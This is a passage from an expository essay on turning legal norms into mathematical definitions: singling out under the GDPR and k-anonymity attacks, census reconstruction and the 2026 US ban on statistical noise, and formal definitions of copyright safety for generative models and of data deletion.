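For example, Nissim's table of four patients, shown earlier, describes patients 3 and 4 as people in their thirties with lung disease who live in ZIP codes 12340–12349. An attacker can add a condition, such as "and the ZIP code is odd". Patient 3 lives in 12345 and patient 4 in 12346, so the longer description fits only patient 3. The attacker could not see the last digits, but the chance that exactly one of two random ZIP codes is odd is about 50%. In a larger group of k people, a condition that fits one person in k on average will fit exactly one of them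 about 37% of the time, for the same reason as the birthday guess. Four columns are too few to make the weight negligible, but a real table may have dozens.

The attack therefore succeeds about 37% of the time with predicates whose baseline is close to zero. It works only when the groups have very specific descriptions, which is why Cohen and Nissim say that k-anonymity "typically" allows it. Some versions of k-anonymity protect people even less. If a publisher sorts the records and replaces each group with the range from its lowest to its highest value, both ends are real people's values. An attacker can then single someone out almost every time if the values are detailed enough to be unique.

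A skeptic could reply that the 37% attack achieves little. The attacker guesses at random within the group and cannot tell whether the guess worked. She learns from the table only that k people fit a very specific description.

Attacks that Cohen published in 2022 answer part of this objection. Cohen (2024) explains in *Crypto & Law (part 1)* that they apply to tables in which the publisher generalizes values step by step, for example from ZIP code 02446 to 0244\* and then to 024\*\*, and stops as soon as the table is k-anonymous. An attacker can then single out every person in the dataset at once, with a probability as close to 100% as she likes. Nissim notes that the attacker needs no other dataset, and that the attack works even if the publisher treats every column as potentially identifying.

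These attacks work because the publisher's choices depend on the data. In one of Cohen's examples, three people with the ZIP codes 02446, 02446 and 02445 all appear as 0244\*. A reader who knows that the publisher removes no more detail than necessary can infer that the three did not all share a ZIP code. However, the attacker must know the population's distribution, and the theorem shows only that some populations and some ways of generalizing allow the attack.

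### Safe releases that fail together

Two techniques that each prevent predicate singling out may not prevent it when a publisher uses both. Exact counts show why. An attacker starts with a condition that should fit about one person, such as "born on March 15" in a dataset of 365 people, and asks for further counts:

| Count requested | Answer | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
| Born on March 15 | 1 | One person has this birthday |
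| Born on March 15 and vegan | 1 | That person is vegan |
| Born on March 15 and speaks Dutch | 0 | That person does not speak Dutch |
| Born on March 15 and owns a car | 1 | That person owns a car |

The first answer is 1 about 37% of the time, and when it is, each later answer reveals a fact about the same person. If each fact is true of half the population, 30 of them together fit fewer than one person in a billion. An attacker who can ask for more counts can raise the chance of success from 37% to nearly 100%.

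Refusing to publish small counts does not prevent this, because the attacker can use the same kind of subtraction that revealed Rick's salary. The attacker can ask how many people are either women or vegans born on March 15, and then subtract the number of women. If the person with that birthday is a man, the difference shows whether he is vegan.

Cohen and Nissim also built a pair of techniques that fail after only two releases. One publishes an encryption key generated from half of the records. The other encrypts the last person's record with the same key and publishes the result. Neither output helps an attacker by itself, but together they reveal the record. Nobody would publish data this way, so the example matters less in practice than the counts do.

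The failure is probably not specific to their definition, since Nissim points out that any formal version of singling out that allows exact counts will have the same problem. A regulator who banned exact counts would ban most official statistics. Cohen and Nissim therefore recommend using their condition to disqualify techniques, but not as the only requirement for approving them.

### The legal theorem

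Nissim calls the conclusion about k-anonymity a "legal theorem". It combines a mathematical result with premises about the law:

1. K-anonymity typically allows predicate singling out. (mathematics)
2. A technique that allows predicate singling out does not prevent singling out as the GDPR means it. (legal premise)
3. A technique that does not prevent singling out does not make data anonymous under the GDPR. (legal premise)
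4. Therefore k-anonymity does not meet the GDPR's standard for anonymization. (conclusion)

A lawyer who accepts the proof can still reject the second step. The predicate may contain an arbitrary condition, such as an odd ZIP code or the output of a hash function, and a court might find that nobody is reasonably likely to identify a person that way. The lawyer could also argue that singling out under the GDPR covers unique records in the published data, which k-anonymity is designed to prevent, but not descriptions of the original data. Cohen and Nissim answer that the Working Party accepted "small or large" combinations of traits and did not limit singling out to data in table form.

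The third step depends on Recital 26, which names singling out as a means of identifying someone. One could object that isolating a record is only a step toward identifying the person.

The theorem concerns k-anonymity as a general method, so it does not prove that a particular k-anonymous table is personal data. In *What a Hybrid Legal-Technical Analysis Teaches Us About Privacy Regulation*, Altman, Cohen and colleagues (2021) conclude, more cautiously than Nissim, that "some" k-anonymous techniques "may allow" singling out.

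There is no matching legal theorem in favor of differential privacy, because the test it passes is necessary but not sufficient.

Altman and colleagues call predicate singling out a hybrid legal-technical concept, a definition that lawyers and computer scientists can both use to analyze the same problem. They say they aim to give regulators formal tools, not to turn the law into mathematics. They recommend that lawyers and technical experts write such definitions together from the start, because a definition that one side writes and the other only reviews may not work for both.

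### The conflict with the Working Party

The Working Party had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In its 2014 opinion, it considered whether singling out was still a risk with each technique, and answered "no" for k-anonymity and "may not" for differential privacy.

A conflict between official guidance and a proof is awkward for researchers who say they are modeling what the regulators meant. Cohen lists three ways to treat the guidance: as correct by definition, as usually correct but with exceptions, or as the regulators' best guess at the time, which may be wrong.

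Nissim and Cohen favor the last of these. They argue that if k-anonymity prevents singling out by definition, no evidence could show that it doesn't. They add that regulators have made this mistake before, by treating the removal of names as anonymization. They also found no mathematical analysis behind the Working Party's answers. Official approval has been unreliable in at least one other case. Altman and colleagues report that CNIL, the French data protection authority, certified a commercial tool as providing "GDPR-level anonymity", and that Cohen and Nissim later showed attackers could use it to reconstruct the underlying data.

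This is a good reason not to treat the 2014 answers as final, but it does not show that the regulators had anything like predicate singling out in mind. They may have meant that no row in the published table should be unique. K-anonymity ensures this for the columns it covers, so on that reading their answer was correct. But that reading gives no guidance for data without rows, such as statistics or an AI model.

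In 2021 Nissim hoped that the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which had replaced the Working Party in 2018, would reconsider the opinion. The board did so five years later, after the EU's highest court changed the question.

### Anonymous to whom?

The court case began with the failure of a Spanish bank, Banco Popular, in 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that handles failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on its preliminary decision about compensation. According to SCL's *Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025), the SRB then passed some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte. The SRB had pseudonymized the comments, meaning it had removed the names but could still trace each comment to its author.

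The Court of Justice decided the case, EDPS v SRB, on September 4, 2025. Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025) lists three holdings. A personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who holds it. Pseudonymized data is not always personal data for the organization that receives it. And the duty to inform people about the use of their data applies when an organization collects it, so the SRB could not avoid this duty by arguing that Deloitte could not identify anyone.

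After this ruling, the same file can be personal data for one organization and anonymous for another. Cohen and Nissim's definition does not account for this difference, because it evaluates a technique regardless of who receives the output. This omission is less important for k-anonymity, because any recipient can carry out the 37% attack using only the published table. Cohen's stronger attack also requires knowledge of the population, which only some recipients will have.

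In November 2025, the European Commission then proposed writing parts of the SRB judgment into the GDPR's definition of personal data, as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The EDPB opposed this change (Stephenson Harwood, *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation*, 2026). The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position on October 21, 2026. It wants to keep the existing definition and add standards for pseudonymization (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). The Council still has to negotiate the final text with the European Parliament, whose members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*.

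### The 2026 draft guidelines

The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) update the 2014 opinion. The board adopted them as a draft on July 7, 2026, and took public comments until October 30. They set out three criteria:

- No Record Isolation: the data contains no unique combination of values that relates to a single person.
- No Linkage: nobody can match a record to another dataset's record of the same person.
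- No Inference: nobody can use the data to work out something specific and meaningful about a person.

Data that meets all three criteria is anonymous, but further analysis may show that data failing one of them is still anonymous. In particular, a unique record makes data personal only if there is a more than insignificant likelihood that someone can use it to distinguish the person from others and treat them differently.

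This makes the third step of the legal theorem harder to defend if "singling out" means only isolation. The draft also requires an identification technique to give sufficiently reliable results. In one of its examples, an analyst infers the salaries of a company's employees but gets only one right and cannot tell which. The EDPB does not count this as identification, and it might say the same of an attacker who is right 37% of the time and cannot tell when.

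However, k-anonymity does not regain its earlier approval. Nissim's table of four patients meets the first criterion because it has no unique rows. But, as shown earlier, a neighbor who knows that a particular woman is in the data can still infer her diagnosis. If someone with that knowledge is reasonably likely to obtain the table, the data fails the third criterion.

The No Inference criterion also has a baseline, which is what could be inferred without the person's data. If a survey finds that green is a popular color, a reader may infer that Connor likes green, but that does not make the finding personal data about him. In harder cases, the EDPB suggests removing the person's records, running the anonymization again and checking whether the inference still works in the same way. If it does, the inference comes from general knowledge about the population rather than from that person's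 data. Differential privacy makes the same kind of comparison, but it covers every possible output and uses ε to limit the difference.

The draft also applies the No Inference criterion to AI models. A model fails if someone can prompt it with facts about a person and get new information that is specific to that person and comes from their data. A developer therefore cannot call a model anonymous just because it contains no list of records. The EDPB also expects AI agents to make re-identification faster and cheaper, so data that is anonymous now may not stay that way.

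Comparing a large model trained with and without one person's records would require training it a second time. Differentially private training limits the difference without a second run, but the developer would still need to know whether regulators accept it and at what ε.

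## Can a proof settle what the law requires? The US census

The US Census Bureau used differential privacy to comply with a confidentiality statute when it published data from the 2020 census. States used that data to draw their voting districts, and opponents of the method sued the Bureau. In June 2026 the Department of Commerce, which oversees the Bureau, banned statistical noise altogether.

The statute is Title 13 of the US Code, also called the Census Act. It requires the Secretary of Commerce to report each state's population, which determines its number of seats in the House of Representatives, and to give the states more detailed counts for drawing districts. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Alabama quotes the Act's two main confidentiality provisions in *Alabama v. United States Department of Commerce* (2021). Section 8 lets the Secretary release statistics that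 "do not disclose the information reported by, or on behalf of, any particular respondent". Section 9 forbids any publication "whereby the data furnished by any particular establishment or individual" can be identified.

Neither section contains a number or describes an attacker. Suppose a reader of a census table goes from 70% to 80% sure of a neighbor's race. The text doesn't settle whether the Bureau has let someone identify the neighbor's data. In Baldrige v. Shapiro (1982), the Supreme Court read the two sections together as a ban on "all disclosure of raw census data". But that case was about the Bureau's address lists, so it did not settle how much a table of statistics may reveal.

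### The reconstruction experiment

Before 1990, the Bureau protected people's privacy mainly by withholding tables that covered too few people. It later began swapping some characteristics between the households that were easiest to recognize. In 2000 and 2010, swapping did not change the total population or the voting-age population of any census block, the smallest area for which the Bureau publishes counts. Many blocks have only a few dozen residents.

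Bureau researchers then tested whether the 2010 tables were still safe. They treated each published figure as an equation that the confidential records had to satisfy, and used a computer to find a set of 308.7 million records that fit, each with a block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. They compared these records with the confidential file, and about 46% matched a real person on all five. If age could be off by a year, 71% matched.

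The reconstructed records had no names, so the researchers searched commercial databases for people of the same age and sex on the same block. This attached names to 138 million records. For 52 million of them, or 17% of the population, the name and all the other details were correct. Only the Bureau could check the matches against the confidential file, so an outside attacker would not have known which 38% were right.

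Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper, demographers at the University of Minnesota, objected that the experiment had no control group. A made-up person will often match somebody on a block by chance. In their simulation, a random combination of age and sex matched someone on the block about 53% of the time. They then gave every made-up person the most common race and ethnicity on the block, and estimated that about 41% would match someone on all four characteristics, which is not much lower than the Bureau's 46%.

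John Abowd, who had led the adoption of differential privacy as the Bureau's chief scientist, replied with colleagues in 2023. They showed that for 70% of blocks, home to 97 million people, only one set of records fit the published tables when ages were grouped into 38 ranges. An attacker could confirm this from the tables alone and so know that those records were right. The researchers also examined 3.4 million people on these blocks who stood out by age and sex and did not share their block's most common race and ethnicity. The attack inferred their race and ethnicity with 95% accuracy, while guessing the block's most common value would have been wrong for all of them.

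This answers the objection about chance, at least for those 3.4 million people. It does not settle the legal question, because an attacker must already know a person's address, age and sex to learn their race. Someone still has to make the legal argument that this counts as identifying the person's data under section 9. That argument is strong, since race is part of what the person reported.

### How the Bureau chose epsilon

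The Bureau announced in 2017 that it would use differential privacy for the 2020 census. According to the privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines, in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, the Bureau tried several methods that stopped the reconstruction attack and chose differential privacy because it kept the statistics most useful.

The 2020 system added random noise to counts at every level, from the whole country down to the block. It then adjusted the noisy counts so that they were whole numbers, none was below zero, and they added up across levels. The Bureau kept three kinds of figures exact: the total population of each state, the number of housing units on each block, and the number of group quarters of each type, such as dormitories and nursing homes, on each block. The differential privacy guarantee does not cover these figures.

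The Bureau released five sets of test data between October 2019 and April 2021 so that states and researchers could see how the noise would affect their work. Many complained that the noise made the data for small areas unusable. On June 9, 2021, a committee of senior Bureau officials chose a total epsilon of 19.61 for the redistricting data, up from 12.2 in the April test data. Of that total, 17.14 was for data about people and 2.47 for data about housing.

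The committee chose the higher number mainly to make the data accurate enough to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters when states draw districts. One target was for the published share of the largest racial or ethnic group to be within 5 percentage points of the true share at least 95% of the time in areas with at least 500 people. In effect, the Bureau decided how accurate the data had to be, then added as much noise as that allowed.

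An epsilon of 17.14 is very large. It makes e^ε about 28 million, so the FERPA theorem would limit only an attacker whose initial chance of guessing correctly was below 1 in 28 million.

The actual protection is probably much better than this worst case. The Bureau divided the total epsilon among many tables and levels of geography, and an attacker would have to combine all of them perfectly to reach the worst case. The Bureau's researchers also ran the reconstruction attack on data from the new system and found that it worked much less well. But the case for the 2020 data then rests largely on experiments, as it does for methods without a theorem. Desfontaines similarly writes that the Bureau did not choose its parameters for "rock-solid provable guarantees".

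The Bureau could not have looked up a better number, because Title 13 does not supply one and specialists have not agreed on one. Dibia, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *We Need a Standard*, interviewed 12 experts on differential privacy. The experts agreed that an organization should disclose its epsilon, but they had limited consensus about the normal range for some of the parameters they discussed.

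### Lawsuits over the 2020 census

Alabama, one of its congressmen and two of its voters sued in March 2021 to stop the Bureau from using differential privacy. They argued that the "tabulations of population" owed to states under Title 13 must be figures without deliberate errors.

Three federal judges refused to block the plan on June 29, 2021, but did not decide whether it was legal. Alabama had sued under a 1997 law that lets any "person aggrieved" by an unlawful statistical method in the census go to court. The judges held that a state is not a "person" under that law. They dismissed several other claims because the plaintiffs had not shown an injury or had sued too early, according to the American Redistricting Project. They let Alabama continue with its claims that the Bureau had not followed proper procedures when it chose the method, as TribLive reported in *Census Bureau dodges challenge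 to controversial privacy tool*. Those claims might have led to a ruling on how the Bureau chose it, but the plaintiffs dropped the case in September 2021.

A second challenge came too late, in September 2025, when two Republican groups in Florida and their presidents sued over differential privacy and over imputation, a method of estimating how many people live at addresses where nobody responded. Representative Byron Donalds joined them in November. They claimed these methods had deprived Florida of two House seats. But differential privacy could not have deprived any state of a seat, because the Bureau added no noise to the state totals that determine seats, as Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) points out.

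In *University of South Florida College Republicans v. Secretary of Commerce* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida did not need to address this. The plaintiffs had four years to sue, and the Bureau had published its redistricting data on August 12, 2021, so even on the most generous count they sued a month late. In a separate opinion, Judge Steven Merryday argued that Congress had written the 1997 law mainly for lawsuits brought before a census, because a census is hard to fix afterward.

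The plaintiffs filed a new complaint that attacked only imputation and asked for a nationwide recount. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida dismissed this complaint too, on July 7, 2026, because the plaintiffs had not shown an injury the court could remedy and had still sued too late. They appealed to the Supreme Court. In October the Justice Department asked the justices to uphold the dismissal, and so did a group of retirees and students who had joined the case to defend the census, according to a statement by the group's backers (Pedroso (2026), in *ICYMI*). The appeal was still pending in mid-October.

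The Supreme Court is unlikely to address privacy in this case. According to *Motion of the Federal Appellees to Affirm*, by Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, the questions before the Court are whether the plaintiffs have standing to challenge imputation and whether they sued in time. Neither the Alabama case nor the Florida case has produced a ruling on whether Title 13 permits differential privacy, let alone whether an epsilon of 19.61 is low enough.

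### The ban on noise

The Secretary of Commerce changed the policy without waiting for a court. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), also known as DAO 216-26, took effect on June 4. It covers everything that the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis publish, and it ranks three ways of protecting data:

1. Coarsening, the preferred method, means publishing less detail, for example by rounding numbers or combining areas.
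2. Suppression, which means withholding figures, is a last resort.
3. Noise infusion, which the order defines as "modifying a dataset by adding random values, or noise, to certain entries", is forbidden.

The order does not override any statute, so sections 8 and 9 still apply in full.

The department says its reason is accuracy, and the order makes "accurate and objective information" a primary objective. Kristen Eichamer, a spokesperson, told NPR that "indiscriminate use of noise infusion", even where no law required it, had undermined confidence in the statistics. She did not respond when NPR asked for examples. At a statistics conference in August, Bureau leaders also said that noise is hard to explain to the people who use the data (Jarosz, Lee and Dick (2026), in *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?*).

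The department is right to worry about confidence. The 2020 data includes blocks where children appear to live without any adults, because the system added noise to the counts of children and adults separately. A local official who sees this has good reason to wonder what else is wrong with the data. Swapping also introduced errors, but they were much harder to notice.

The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy*, from August 2026, explains that the ban also covers swapping and most uses of synthetic data, meaning artificial records that imitate real ones. The ban therefore rules out the methods that the Bureau used for the 2000 and 2010 censuses as well as the one it used in 2020. The Bureau does not have to withdraw anything it has already published. The main changes that it and its leaders have described are:

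| Product | What changes |
|---|---|
| 2030 census | The Bureau has to redesign its protections and plans to release test data in mid-2027 |
| American Community Survey | One-year data for 2025 is delayed indefinitely, and the full change takes until 2029 |
| County Business Patterns | The Bureau is looking for a replacement for noise |
| Quarterly Financial Report | The Bureau returns to suppression |
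| Job and commuting data built from state records | Noise continues for now where agreements with states require it |
| Most economic indicators | Nothing, because they already rely on suppression |

The word "noise" also needed interpretation. Jarosz and colleagues report that the Bureau will still allow probabilistic rounding, in which a computer rounds a count up or down at random, because it leaves the underlying records intact. For example, a count of 6 might become 5 four times out of five and 10 otherwise. But the usual way of achieving differential privacy, adding a random number to a finished count, also leaves the records intact, and the Bureau considers that forbidden.

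Probabilistic rounding is no substitute for differential privacy. A count of exactly 5 always stays 5, so if a reader already knows that the true count was either 5 or 6, a published figure of 10 reveals that it was 6.

### The brewery example

Cynthia Dwork argues in *An American privacy emergency*, a post on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, that the permitted methods will fail. Abowd and five others also signed the post, which builds on Nathan Goldschlag's example of a county's brewery statistics. If the county has one brewery, the total number of brewery workers reveals the size of its staff. If it has two, each owner can subtract their own staff from the total to learn the other's. Title 13 protects businesses as well as people, so the Bureau has to hide these figures, for instance by combining categories.

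Dwork and her co-signers show that combining categories can fail as well. In their example, two towns each have one brewery and one bottling company. The post gives no staff numbers, but suppose they are as follows:

| | Brewery | Bottler | Total for town |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Bend | 40 (publicly owned) | 12 | A = 52 |
| South Bend | 25 | 8 (publicly owned) | B = 33 |
| Total for industry | C = 65 | D = 20 | |

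The Bureau publishes only the totals A, B, C and D, each of which covers two companies. A reader cannot work out from these alone how many workers any one company has. The North Bend brewery could have any number from 33 to 51, because different staff counts at the other three companies would give the same totals.

The Bureau then publishes one more total, for the two publicly owned companies: E = 40 + 8 = 48. Adding C and E counts the North Bend brewery twice and both South Bend companies once. Subtracting B removes the South Bend companies, so the North Bend brewery has

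(C + E − B) / 2 = (65 + 48 − 33) / 2 = 40

workers. The rest follows by subtraction: 52 − 40 = 12, 65 − 40 = 25 and 48 − 40 = 8. Every total was a reasonable precaution by itself, and together they reveal all four companies exactly. This is the composition problem again, now with a method that the order prefers.

Dwork and her co-signers conclude that without noise, "confidentiality is destroyed by elementary calculations". The example does not quite prove this, because the order also allows the Bureau to round. If it rounded every total to the nearest 5, it would publish A = 50, B = 35, C = 65, D = 20 and E = 50. A reader could then work out only that the North Bend brewery has between 37 and 43 workers. The Bureau could also suppress E, which would restore the range of 33 to 51.

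Noise would not easily make such a small table both private and useful either. To hide whether a company with 40 workers is in the data, the random errors would have to be about as large as the company, which would make a total of 52 meaningless. Noise has an advantage when an agency publishes millions of figures. The Bureau can add up the epsilons in differential privacy to get a limit on the total leak, whereas rounding and suppression require it to search for every combination of tables that might reveal someone's information, and it could miss one.

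Title 13 also leaves open whether the Bureau has let someone identify the brewery's data if a competitor can tell from a rounded table that the brewery has between 37 and 43 workers. A lawyer has to decide whether that range is too narrow, because mathematics can only establish what the range is.

### Is the ban a policy choice or a technical one?

The critics expect either less privacy or less data. The Association of Public Data Users, in *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (2026), warns that small places will lose the most. In Kansas, 33 counties have fewer than 4,000 people, and the Bureau may have to merge such places into larger areas or publish nothing about them. Abowd told NPR that most political mapmakers would probably find the resulting redistricting data unusable. The last redistricting data without noise, from the 1980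 census, had no voting-age counts and covered only some areas block by block.

The association also disputes that the ban will make statistics more accurate. Arithmetic supports the association's view in at least some cases. Rounding a count to the nearest 10 changes it by 2.5 on average, while noise at an epsilon of 0.5 changes it by 2. But the error from rounding never exceeds 5, and every reader can see how large it might be.

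These critics are not a random sample of experts. Dwork helped invent differential privacy, Abowd brought it to the census, and Jae June Lee signed Dwork's post and co-wrote the account of the August conference. But the association reports that some critics of the 2020 system also oppose the ban. Brookings' *What's the noise?* reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has asked whether the department had enough technical evidence and consulted enough experts.

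Dwork and her co-signers also accuse the administration of acting for political reasons. They quote the Center for Renewing America, a group founded by White House budget director Russell Vought, which complained that differential privacy would make it "impossible to ascertain the status of individuals" even if the census asked about citizenship. This complaint is troubling because section 9 exists to prevent such disclosures about individuals. Bureau leaders also said that Vought's office had repeatedly raised concerns about noise. Still, the quotation shows what one advocacy group wanted, and the order gives a different reason.

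The ban may also affect which questions the census includes. Jarosz and colleagues report that leaked planning documents cite it as a reason to drop race and ethnicity questions from the 2030 census. The administration has since proposed removing those questions and leaving noncitizens without green cards out of the count (Law360's *Trump Admin Floats Barring Many Noncitizens From Census*). The public comment period ended on October 13, 2026 (Hardy 2026, *Counted*).

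At the August conference, the Bureau's acting director, George Cook, said its interpretation of Title 13 had not changed. The Bureau still believes the law forbids publishing data that lets people re-identify someone, including by reconstruction. Bureau leaders added that how much risk to accept has always been a policy decision. Several audience members replied that ranking accuracy above other goals may be a policy decision, but banning a method is a technical one that experts should make.

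The Bureau's leaders are right about risk, since the 19.61 did not come from a theorem. The Secretary can also restrict methods, unless a court finds that the restriction breaks a law. But the Secretary cannot choose accuracy, detail and confidentiality independently. Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved in 2003 that publishing too many statistics too accurately lets an attacker reconstruct nearly the whole dataset. Their result holds whether the errors come from noise or from rounding.

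So if the Bureau keeps its reading of Title 13 and gives up noise, it will have to publish less detail or round more heavily. In 2027, the Bureau plans to release its test data together with a simulated version of the confidential census file. Outsiders will then be able to test how well this works by running a reconstruction attack on the coarsened tables and checking the results against the simulated records. Until now, only the Bureau could do such a check. A new administration could revoke the order before the 2030 census.

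## Does the method work for copyright, data deletion and discrimination?

Researchers have also tried to define copyright infringement and data deletion mathematically, and US regulators wrote a numerical test for discrimination in hiring as early as 1978. Anyone who formalizes a norm has to answer five questions, which the two privacy models answered as follows:

| Question | FERPA model | Predicate singling out |
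|---|---|---|
| Who is the adversary or affected party? | A member of the school community with general knowledge of the students | Someone who knows the population but nothing about the people in the data |
| What is the baseline? | Her best guess without the school's statistics | The chance that an equally specific description fits exactly one person |
| Is the condition necessary or sufficient? | Sufficient | Necessary |
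| Does it survive composition? | Yes, if the school uses differential privacy | No |
| Who sets the numbers? | Nobody so far | Nobody so far |

### Near access-freeness

Under US law, a copyright owner who sues for copying must prove that the defendant had access to the work and produced something substantially similar. Independent creation is lawful, so two poets who have never met can write the same poem and each own a copyright in it. An AI model has had access to everything in its training data, and its users can't easily tell whether an output resembles one of those works.

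Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, use a model without access as the baseline. For each copyrighted work C, they imagine a "safe" model trained without C. In the strictest version of their definition, a model p is k-near access-free if, for every work C, prompt x and output y,

p(y | x) ≤ 2^k × safe_C(y | x).

If the safe model would produce something like C by accident once in a trillion tries and k is 10, the real model does so at most about once in a billion.

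This resembles differential privacy, but it limits only what the model outputs. A model that stores its whole training set can pass, as long as it never reproduces the works. Vyas and colleagues defend this difference by noting that leaking a few bits of a medical record may violate someone's privacy, while copying a few bits of a novel is unlikely to infringe copyright.

They also show how to build such a model. A developer splits the training data so that each copyrighted work is in only one half, and trains a model on each half. The final model gives every output the lower of the two models' probabilities, rescaled so that the probabilities of all outputs add up to 100%.

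Suppose two models have each memorized a different photograph, which they reproduce half the time, and otherwise produce the same mix of original pictures. Each photograph has zero probability under the model that wasn't trained on it, so the combined model produces neither. The original pictures become twice as likely as in either model alone, which corresponds to k = 1.

The definition does not specify what value of k is acceptable or how to choose the safe models, and both may differ between poems and images. It also leaves out fair use, and its inventors said they could not guarantee that it would prevent infringement in every setting.

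### The objection that copyright is not privacy

Differential privacy treats any noticeable influence of one person's data as a problem. Copyright law often encourages influence, as Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues argue in *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (2023). Anyone may reuse the ideas and facts in a book, and sometimes the author's expression. For example, the Supreme Court accepted that 2 Live Crew's parody of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman" could be fair use. A model that was not trained on the song would almost never write that parody, so a near access-free model would almost never write it either.

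The test can also be too lenient. Lynn Goldsmith photographed the singer Prince, and Andy Warhol made 16 portraits from her photograph. If a training set contains the portraits, a model can reproduce Goldsmith's protected expression even if it never had access to the photograph. Removing only the photograph would not produce a safe model.

Letting the safe model for Orbison's song learn from the song in permitted ways would not be enough to fix the parody problem, because the final model has to stay close to every safe model at once. If the safe model for Goldsmith's photograph learns nothing from the song, it gives the parody almost no probability, and the final model must do the same. Elkin-Koren and colleagues would rather use such methods to help courts measure things like originality than to decide who infringed.

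A condition can be sufficient for non-infringement even if it rejects some lawful outputs, so the parody objection does not defeat it. The Warhol objection is more serious, because a condition that allows infringing outputs is not sufficient.

### How a compliant model can copy verbatim

Aloni Cohen, who also worked on singling out, gives two constructions in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) that show the definition can fail even without derivative works.

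In one example, the training procedure adds an index that lists each work under a description of its ideas, which copyright does not protect. A user asks for advice in rhyme about setting out in life, which matches the description of Dr. Seuss's *Oh, the Places You'll Go!* The book is in one half of the training data, so the model trained on that half always returns it. The model trained on the other half almost always writes something else, but has a tiny chance, say 1 in 10^100, of producing the book by accident.

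The developer now takes the lower of the two probabilities for each text. This is zero for every text except the book, because the first model only ever produces the book. Rescaling then raises the book's probability from 1 in 10^100 to 100%, so the combined model recites it. The guarantee that Vyas and colleagues proved for this method still holds, because it lets k vary with the prompt, but k is about 332 here, which makes the limit meaningless.

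A fixed k for all prompts does not solve the problem, because the definition fails under composition, meaning that a limit on each answer does not limit what a user can learn from many answers. For example, a safe model might answer every prompt with a fair coin flip, while a second model stores its training data as a string of bits and answers prompt number 7 with a coin slightly biased toward the seventh bit. With k = 0.1, the coin may favor the correct side 53.6% of the time. A user who repeats the prompt 1,000 times and takes the majority answer gets the bit right about 99% of the time, and with enough prompts can reconstruct the entire dataset. A randomized survey question has the same weakness when a researcher asks it ten times.

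Nobody would build these models on purpose, and Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may still be useful in practice. But Li, Shen and Kawaguchi also found experimental evidence of a problem when they attacked image models protected by a version of the method. With a work's original caption as the prompt, one attempt infringed 0.40% of the time, and repeated attempts raised the rate to 13.64%. They had changed the algorithm, however, so the original theorem does not directly cover what they tested.

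### Clean-room protection

Cohen's replacement is meant to protect only "blameless" users, who would not have caused the copying themselves, because no model can stop someone from pasting in a novel and asking for a copy.

Cohen takes his baseline from reverse engineering. In a clean room, engineers build a compatible product from a description of what the original does, without ever seeing the original. If the two products look alike, the engineers did not copy. For an AI model, he imagines removing a copyrighted work, and everything that stems from it, from the training data. A user is β-blameless if, whichever work is removed, the probability that the user would still produce something similar to that work, or to any other work absent from the data, is at most β when using a model trained on the remaining data. Training is (κ, β)-clean if every β-blameless user copies with probability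 at most κ when using the real model.

Cohen proves that differentially private training meets this definition if the dataset is "golden", which means that at most one item in it stems from any copyrighted work. A golden dataset could contain Goldsmith's photograph or one Warhol portrait based on it, but not both. Removing a work then changes at most one item, so differential privacy limits the effect. Adding up the risk over all N copyrighted works to which the dataset gives access yields

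κ = (e^ε × N + 1) × β + N × δ.

With ε = 5, N = 200,000 and δ = 0, the upper limit on the risk of copying, κ, is about 30 million times β. Cohen conjectures that a careful user can achieve a β of one in a million or one in a billion. At one in a billion, the risk is at most 3%. At one in a million, κ is above 1, so it doesn't limit the risk. Cohen gives the example of a person writing a wedding toast who accepts a 10% risk. He says this person needs a β of about one in a million, but by his formula, β must be about three in a billion.

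The true risk is probably much lower, since the formula adds up the risk of copying every work, including ones that look nothing like what the user wants, such as The Cat in the Hat when the user wants a realistic picture of a bird.

Other obstacles are harder to remove. Cohen calls it "hopeless" to build a golden dataset large enough to train a general-purpose model from scratch, though he thinks one with tens of thousands of items is feasible for fine-tuning. Nobody, including the user, can check whether the user is blameless. Cohen also admits that he has no good argument that people can avoid copying works they know, except that they seem to manage it every day.

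The definition also leaves the meaning of "substantially similar" and "ideas" to the courts. The proof holds whatever those words mean, so this is a sensible way to formalize part of a norm. Cohen proposes that the company providing a model should pay if the model copies a work that appears too often in the training data, a condition experts can check.

### Deletion as if the data had never been there

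Under certain conditions, Article 17 of the GDPR gives people the right to have a company erase their personal data. Companies often fail to comply. *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (Sun, Guggenberger and Shastri, 2026) counts about one penalty every nine days.

*Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan, 2020) defines deletion by comparing two worlds. In the real world, Alice gives a company her data and later asks the company to delete it. In the ideal world, she never contacts the company. The company complies if its memory and everything other people have seen have almost the same joint probability distribution in both worlds.

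The definition of data deletion applies only to honest companies, since no definition can stop a dishonest one from keeping a secret copy. An honest company can still fail to meet it. If the company stores files next to each other and erases one, the gap may reveal the size of the missing file and perhaps who owned it. A company that handles one user's deletion request correctly also handles requests from many users correctly, as long as the users act independently.

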